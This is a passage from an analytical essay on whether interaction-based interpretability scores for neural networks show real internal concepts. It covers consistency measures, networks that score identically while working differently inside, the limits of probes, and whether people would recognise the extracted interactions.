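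β treats the same network differently. The AND interaction of "well" and "made" comes only from outputs in which "not" is masked, so it is 1 in every review that contains these words. The interaction among all three words is always −2. Both have a β of 1. Correct handling of negation therefore looks inconsistent by one score and perfectly consistent by the other.

The network may well have two concepts, one for "well made" and another for its negation, but this doesn't resolve the problem with D(m), because it means that two orderly patterns can produce mixed signs in a pair's effect. A low D(m) is a reason to look at which variables reverse the effect, but it doesn't by itself show that the network has failed to learn something.

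β can miss a clean rule too. As the product of two table columns showed, the same rule gives effects of opposite sign when samples lie on different sides of a baseline. One possible defence is that a concept worth the name should favour or oppose a category regardless of the sample. But that would exclude many useful relationships between quantities, such as a dose that helps heavy patients and harms light ones.

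### Identical scores from different networks

All of these measures use only a network's outputs on a fixed set of masked inputs. Any two networks that agree on those outputs get the same scores, whatever happens inside them. One of the networks could be a lookup table that stores an output for each masked input and has no general rule.

A small example shows what the scores leave out. Network A has a unit that switches on only when "green" and "hand" are both visible, and this unit adds 1.2 to the output. Network B has no such unit. It adds 1.2 for each visible word, and another unit subtracts 1.2 when at least one of the words is visible:

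| Visible words | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 1.2 |

The AND interaction is 1.2 in both networks. If we disable the last unit in each, network A loses its only effect, while in network B each word still has an effect of 1.2 on its own. An experiment on the internal units can therefore reveal a difference that no score calculated from the original outputs can detect.

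For one sample, AND interactions also use a narrow set of inputs, in which each variable takes only its actual value or its baseline. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂³ agree whenever both variables are 0 or 1, so they have identical interactions if those are the baseline and actual values. But when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, the first function gives 2 and the second gives 4. Comparing more samples reduces this problem for β, but for D(m) it remains within every sample.

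Zhang and colleagues give the strongest reply, which is that interactions belong to the whole network, not to particular neurons, and that this is an advantage. Interactions carry over between samples and between models more than individual neurons do, so they may be a more fundamental description. This is right for some purposes. Someone who wants to predict how an output will change when part of an image is hidden doesn't need to know whether the network works like A or like B.

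But even when an interaction carries over between networks, they may not share an internal state. A and B have exactly the same interaction but produce it differently. Ren, Gao and colleagues' explanation of sparsity also supports this. They attribute sparsity to the task, because a network that must still work on partly hidden inputs usually has few strong interactions, whatever its architecture. Zhang and colleagues add that similar patterns may emerge in other kinds of black-box system. The more widely sparse interactions occur, the less we can infer from them about how any particular system works.

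Cheng, Cheng and colleagues come closer to the internal meaning by measuring interactions inside the network. For each layer, they train a linear classifier to perform the network's task from that layer's features alone, then calculate AND and OR interactions from the classifier's log-odds. In most of the networks they tested, the early and middle layers gradually fitted the interactions of the final output but also picked up many redundant ones, which later layers removed. Neighbouring layers had similar interactions.

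This is evidence about internal features. The raw score of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of those features, so any joint effect in the score must already be present in at least one of them. With more than two categories, the log-odds can add joint effects of their own. But the method can't establish that the network uses the same information. Suppose a layer contains a unit that detects "green hand" and no later layer uses its output. The new classifier could rely on that unit even though the unit doesn't affect the original network's output.

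Interpretability researchers call such a classifier a probe, and Cheng, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that probes have limitations. One common safeguard is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe predicts these nearly as well as the real labels, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the features represent. This check was designed for probes and applies to D(m) and β only by analogy. Published criticism of these two scores from outside the group is hard to find, and the closest outside arguments are about other methods.

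Many philosophical accounts of representation set an even higher standard. They require that an internal state carry information about something, that the system use the state because it carries this information, and that the state can be wrong. For example, a state that represents a wheel is wrong if a round table activates it. These accounts don't address consistency scores, but an AND interaction doesn't meet their last requirement. It is calculated by adding and subtracting the network's outputs, and although it can reduce accuracy, it has no content that could be true or false.

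To support the claim that a network encodes a concept internally, researchers would need to find the state behind an interaction and change it. If suppressing that state removed the joint effect of "green" and "hand" but left other effects alone, that would be good evidence that the network uses that state. Zhang and colleagues propose inspecting and adjusting what a network has learned at the level of interactions. Success would show that people can control an interaction, though the change might be spread over the whole network.

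Li and Zhang write that it is still hard to call interactions "an essential explanation" of a network, and they list telling memorisation apart from reasoning among the unsolved problems. Ren, Gao and colleagues likewise write that it is hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation. Chen and colleagues add that interactions which don't generalise are hard to accept as faithful patterns at all, and they offer their method for extracting shared interactions as a remedy.

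### Would a person recognise it?

Zhou and colleagues don't think that interactions exactly match human concepts, and say that their analysis doesn't depend on a match. They give the example of a small ball and a large ball in a picture. People find them about equally easy to understand, but for a network that has to check that all the pixels of a ball have the same colour, the large one involves an interaction among many more variables. The same concept can therefore vary in complexity when complexity is measured by interaction size.

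The interactions bear some resemblance to human concepts. Li and Zhang describe them as partly in line with intuition, and Zhou and colleagues found that salient interactions in photographs usually consisted of patches showing distinctive parts of the object. A researcher who sees the eyes, nose and mouth in a list of strong effects will easily read them as "face".

The choice of variables makes such readings too easy. Once people have divided a face into parts such as the eyes, cheeks, nose and mouth, each of the 511 possible sets of parts can be described in ordinary language. "Nose, mouth and chin" sounds like the lower face, and "forehead and hair" sounds like the top of the head. A set chosen at random would often seem meaningful too, so the names alone are weak evidence that the network encodes a concept.

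A fairer test would show people salient interactions mixed with random sets of the same sizes, all unlabelled, and ask them to pick out the ones that matter for the category. It would also ask whether each effect is positive or negative. This is harder, because a negative interaction between two wheels may only correct for the overlap in what they contribute separately, so people might recognise the wheels at once and still expect the wrong sign. A high β would make the correct sign easier to learn from examples, but it wouldn't make the pattern more familiar.
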